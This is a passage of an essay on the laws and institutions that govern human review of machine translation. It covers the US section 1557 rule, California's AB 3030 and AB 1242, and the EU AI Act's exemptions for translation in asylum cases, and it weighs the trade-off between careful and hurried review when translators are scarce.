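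Whether a non-speaker can review a translation may depend on the decision. A trained doctor who doesn't speak the language can refuse a translation that looks wrong, rewrite English that the software might mistranslate, and recognise when a language or type of text is too dangerous for the software. The doctor could also reasonably approve an appointment reminder in Spanish, where an error would do little harm. Approving a change of medication in Chinese requires someone who reads Chinese and either knows the medicine or checks with someone who does.

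A bilingual expert doesn't have to be present for every decision. Ehrensberger-Dow (2023) argues that professional translators who understand machine translation well could advise clients who lack the linguistic expertise to judge which mix of machine output, post-editing and professional translation suits their texts. Such an adviser might test the software on a hospital's discharge sheets in each language, then list what staff may send out without expert help. A doctor using the list at night would still have to decide which item their text belongs to.

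## What do laws and institutions require of human review?

In the United States, the doctor with the kidney patient isn't allowed to approve the Chinese translation alone. Nearly every hospital takes federal money, and those that do must have a qualified human translator review a machine translation of that kind of text.

The requirement comes from section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs on several grounds, including national origin. According to the National Health Law Program's *Title VI and Section 1557 Language Access Requirements* (2025), it applies to anyone who receives federal financial assistance, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and bodies set up under Title I of the Act. They must take reasonable steps to give people with limited English "meaningful access" to care.

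The rule on machine translation is a single sentence in section 92.201 of the federal regulations, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three cases:

- The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

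Meeting one of these conditions is enough. "Hold the kidney medicine" arguably meets all three, since the patient's health depends on it and "hold" has a technical meaning. According to an article in the National Law Review, many healthcare documents are likely to meet at least one. Even an appointment reminder could arguably qualify, because a patient who gets the wrong date misses the appointment. The section doesn't explain when accuracy is "essential", so someone at the hospital has to decide, and a busy doctor has a reason to decide that it isn't.

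All three conditions concern the text, not the language or the software, although both greatly affect the risk. The rule requires the same review for Spanish as for Somali, even though the Seattle study found far more harmful errors in Somali. It also doesn't require a second check of a qualified translator's own work, though professionals make harmful errors too.

The rule covers written text. When the law requires interpreting for a conversation, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter, so it could not instead have someone review a translation app's output.

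### Who counts as a qualified translator

HHS quotes the definition of a qualified translator in a letter to healthcare organisations, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024). A qualified translator has demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both languages. They can translate accurately and impartially, using any necessary specialised vocabulary and "without changes, omissions, or additions", and they follow translators' ethical principles, including confidentiality. HHS adds that employees don't qualify just by describing themselves as proficient.

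This excludes a bilingual receptionist whose language skills nobody has tested. It also excludes a doctor who reads no Chinese, even with on-screen aids, although those aids could help the doctor choose which translation to send to a translator first.

The definition covers knowledge of the two languages and, through the specialised vocabulary, some knowledge of the subject. It doesn't include skill in comparing a translation with its source or knowledge of how machine translation fails, so someone could meet it and still be poor at noticing a missing "no" in a machine translation. It also doesn't specify a test or qualification, whereas the ISO translation standards require degrees or years of experience.

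### Emergencies and warnings

Under the letter, if an emergency medical technician has to treat someone urgently and no other language help is available, it may be reasonable to use machine translation while somebody finds an interpreter. A qualified translator must then check the translation as soon as practicable.

A late check can still help if it leads somebody to phone a patient who is taking the wrong dose. But the letter has no instructions for hospitals on what to do when the check reveals an error. The check also requires a saved copy of the text, which the Kansas trooper didn't keep.

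For text that needs no review, the letter separately recommends telling patients that the translation may contain errors. According to the National Law Review, when HHS issued the rule itself in May 2024, it rejected a request to require human checks of all machine translation and chose not to require hospitals to tell patients when they use it.

The letter's wording on which texts need only a warning is careless. Under the regulation, any one of the three conditions triggers a review, so a text is exempt only if it meets none of them. The letter joins the three exemptions with "or", which, read literally, would let a hospital skip the review of "take two tablets a day" because the sentence contains no technical language. A hospital would be unwise to rely on that reading, because the regulation is binding and the letter, according to its own footnote, is not. The emergency allowance has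 the same problem, since Section 92.201 has an emergency exception for using untrained adults or children as interpreters but none for machine translation.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The sentence on machine translation was still in force, unchanged, in the federal code of 20 July 2026, though several things around it have changed.

In 2025, President Trump signed an order making English the official language of the United States, and the Department of Justice issued a memorandum to implement it. Both apply only to federal agencies and do not change the duties of hospitals and other funded providers, according to *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* from the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group. Shortly before the 5 July 2025 deadline for fully implementing the language requirements, the Medical Group Management Association, which represents medical practices,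 sent HHS a letter asking it not to enforce them and complaining of "costly administrative burdens".

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts of the 2024 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against national origin discrimination, on which language access depends. The 2024 letter also remains in place, at least formally. It was not among the civil-rights documents that HHS withdrew in January 2026 in *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192*.

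A change in July 2026 may matter more. HHS ended "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, an older law against discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. A policy has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, intentionally or not. A hospital that sends everyone home with English instructions usually doesn't intend to harm Chinese speakers, so disparate impact was a natural ground for challenging the practice.

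LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) says the change applies only to Title VI. Section 92.201 explicitly lists its own duties, and a patient doesn't have to prove bad intent to point out that no translator reviewed a text. I therefore expect the review rule to stand for now, though a hospital might use the change to argue that HHS has also read section 1557 too broadly.

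Enforcement is weak regardless of these changes. HHS can review a hospital's compliance on its own initiative, but it also depends on people to complain. A patient who gets a fluent but wrong Chinese sheet has no reason to complain and no way of knowing whether a translator saw it.

### California's disclaimer and its failed definition

Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, healthcare providers who use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human. The law doesn't require human review. It probably covers a discharge sheet translated by ChatGPT.

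AB 3030 lets providers leave out the disclaimer if a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed the message. This exemption makes much less sense for a translation than for an English message drafted by AI, which a doctor can check. The law requires the reviewer to have a healthcare license but not to know the language. A doctor who reads no Chinese could presumably look over the English, approve the Chinese and remove the only warning the patient would have had. A hospital can't rely on AB 3030 alone, because the federal rule would still require a qualified translator for anything critical.

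Patients can't tell from a general disclaimer which sentence to doubt. The contact details may help more if whoever answers the phone speaks the patient's language.

A second California bill, AB 1242, went much further by defining "translation". Under the text on GovBuddy's *AB 1242* page, machine output isn't a translation unless a qualified translator "reviews and appropriately revises" it before it reaches its audience. The translator must be proficient in both languages, know healthcare terms in both, and adhere to professional ethics. The definition has no exception for emergencies.

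However, the bill would have applied the definition only to language-access plans within the California Health and Human Services Agency, a group of state departments, so it wouldn't have made unreviewed translation illegal in a private clinic. The definition also excluded text converted by a machine "or done online", which, taken literally, could include the work of a human translator typing into a website.

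The Assembly passed AB 1242, but a Senate committee held it on 13 August 2026. CalMatters still lists the bill as in progress, but it has almost certainly failed because the two-year session's deadline for passing bills was the end of August. Supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

### The EU's AI Act and the asylum file

The European Union's AI Act has no rule specifically for translation. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, most of which are intended for uses listed in Annex III. The list includes helping authorities examine asylum applications and helping judges interpret facts and law. A tool that translates hospital discharge sheets is probably not on the list, since the healthcare entries are about who gets services and how urgently.

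Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets people oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

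Awareness of automation bias is the least useful item on that list for translation, because it doesn't help an asylum officer who reads no Persian tell whether a sentence has been translated correctly. The duty to enable correct interpretation of the output could be more useful if it meant giving that officer access to a Persian translator, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require that.

The duties may not apply to translation. Under Article 6, a system in one of the listed areas can avoid the high-risk class if it meets one of four conditions and poses no significant risk of harm. The fourth condition, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers a system intended to "perform a preparatory task" to one of the listed assessments. Recital 53, in the Act's introduction, explains the exemption and includes "AI systems used for translation of initial documents" among its examples. Recitals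 guide how courts read the Act but aren't binding.

The recital's reason for the exemption is that a preparatory system's output has very little effect on the assessment that follows. That is plausible if an office uses the software to find which of 200 pages are bank statements and a translator later works on the ones that matter, though a document wrongly sorted as irrelevant may never reach the translator. The reason isn't plausible when the software translates the applicant's own account of why she fled.

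Suppose she writes in Persian about the relative who was arrested with her. Persian uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", and the software translates it as "he". At the interview she talks about her sister. The officer, who has read only the English, may think she has changed her story. The translation was preparatory in that it came first, but it can still harm her case because the officer assesses her credibility by comparing her later answers with it.

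The recital doesn't define "initial documents", so both readings are open. The opening of Recital 53 supports the stricter one, because it limits the exemption to systems that don't materially influence a decision or don't substantially harm the interests at stake. A translated personal statement could easily do both. According to the law firm Freshfields, draft guidelines from the European Commission also limit the exemption for parts of larger systems to components that are genuinely separable and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose. A translation module that feeds a program for scoring an applicant's credibility would probably fail that test, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk.

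The software supplier is the first to decide whether the exemption applies. It has to document its reasoning before selling the system, register the system, and show the documents to the authorities if they ask. It can't know how carefully each asylum office will treat the output, and it saves money by deciding that the system isn't high-risk.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. The duties for the uses in Annex III, including asylum and the courts, now apply from 2 December 2027.

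### Four questions for any review rule

To protect a patient or an asylum seeker, a rule has to specify which text needs review and require a reviewer who can judge it. The reviewer also needs enough time, and someone has to check how many errors remain after review. The table compares the four laws on these points.

| | Which text needs review? | What must the reviewer know? | What time or support? | Does anyone measure missed errors? |
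|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 rule | Text that meets any of the three conditions | Both languages, any specialised vocabulary, translators' ethics | Not stated | Not required |
| AB 3030 | None, but unreviewed clinical messages need a disclaimer | Healthcare, not the language | Not stated | Not required |
| AB 1242 (not passed) | Any machine output that is to count as a translation | Both languages, healthcare terms, translators' ethics | Not stated in the definition | Not stated in the definition |
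| AI Act | Output of high-risk systems, which may exclude translation | Whatever competence and training is "necessary" | "Necessary" support, no amount given | The provider must state the system's accuracy, but not the reviewer's |

The section 1557 rule does best on the first two questions. It does slightly better on the fourth than the table suggests, because HHS can consider how effective a hospital's written language procedures are when judging compliance, and the 2024 letter suggests that organisations regularly monitor their language services. But a hospital could follow that advice by counting the sheets a translator signed, without finding out how many were wrong.

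Of the four, only the AI Act mentions support for the reviewer. It also requires providers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy. But the number of errors that reach the patient depends on both that accuracy and the share of errors the reviewer catches.

### Should review be mandatory?

The best reason for mandatory review is that the people who want to use a translation usually can't judge it, even with an aid. A qualified translator can also correct a faulty sheet instead of just rejecting it, so the patient gets one they can use.

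A legal duty also affects budgets. A hospital that is allowed to skip the review has little reason to employ someone who reads Armenian. Without a rule, the choice is often left to individual workers with phones, as seems to happen in British public services.

HHS has long preferred this middle course to a ban. When commenters on an earlier version of the rule asked the department to prohibit automated translation altogether, it refused because a ban "may unintentionally stifle innovation", the trade publication Slator reported.

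Critics of compulsory review can object that it becomes a formality or makes patients wait. The Open Knowledge Association found that review did become a formality among its Wikipedia translators. The section 1557 rule sets no minimum standard for the review, so a two-minute glance seems to satisfy it as well as a line-by-line comparison would.

The evidence for delay is less direct, but the shortage of qualified translators behind it is real. A report by the US Commission on Civil Rights, as summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *What the New U.S. Civil Rights Language Access Report Means for Healthcare*, lists the difficulty of finding them, especially for less common languages, among the obstacles to access. It also lists overreliance on machine translation without clear quality controls. The two problems probably make each other worse, since staff who can't find a translator are more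 likely to use the software unchecked.

Both objections stem from a shortage of translators' time. At the speed of the linguists in the study by Brewster and colleagues, correcting a 300-word discharge sheet would take about 28 minutes. A translator working eight hours without a break could correct about 16. If 40 patients need a sheet that day, the hospital can have the translator correct 16 properly and leave 24 patients waiting, or allow 12 minutes for each sheet and finish all 40.

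Suppose also that each sheet contains one harmful error, and that a careful review stops 60% of these errors but a hurried one stops only 20%. Both rates are invented, though the 60% is close to what professionals with highlights achieved on planted errors.

| | Sheets reviewed | Errors stopped | Reviewed sheets that are still wrong | Patients without a sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 16 | about 10 | about 6 | 24 |
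| Hurried review | 40 | 8 | 32 | 0 |

The hurried review stops fewer errors in total, and patients take home 32 wrong sheets that a qualified translator has approved. A doctor who sees that approval may not ask the patient to repeat the plan back, so some of these sheets could do more harm than if nobody had claimed to check them. The hurried hospital still looks better on paper because it can show a translator's approval for all 40 sheets, while the careful hospital has 24 patients with a reason to complain.

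Defenders of the rule can fairly reply that the careful hospital should hire more translators. Section 92.201 requires language help to be timely as well as accurate, so a staff shortage doesn't excuse giving patients only English. Hiring enough Spanish translators is feasible in a large city, but it is harder to have a Somali translator available at two in the morning, and a small practice can't keep a translator for every language its patients speak.

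Another answer is to match the amount of review to the risk, but the law limits this. Under section 1557, a hospital must have a translator review any machine-translated text for which accuracy is essential. This would apply even if the hospital's own tests showed that its Spanish translations of a standard wound-care sheet were as safe as a professional's, and it would make sense to move review time to Somali. The hospital could still have a translator approve the wound-care sheet once and reuse it for every patient, leaving more time for instructions that a doctor writes for one patient.
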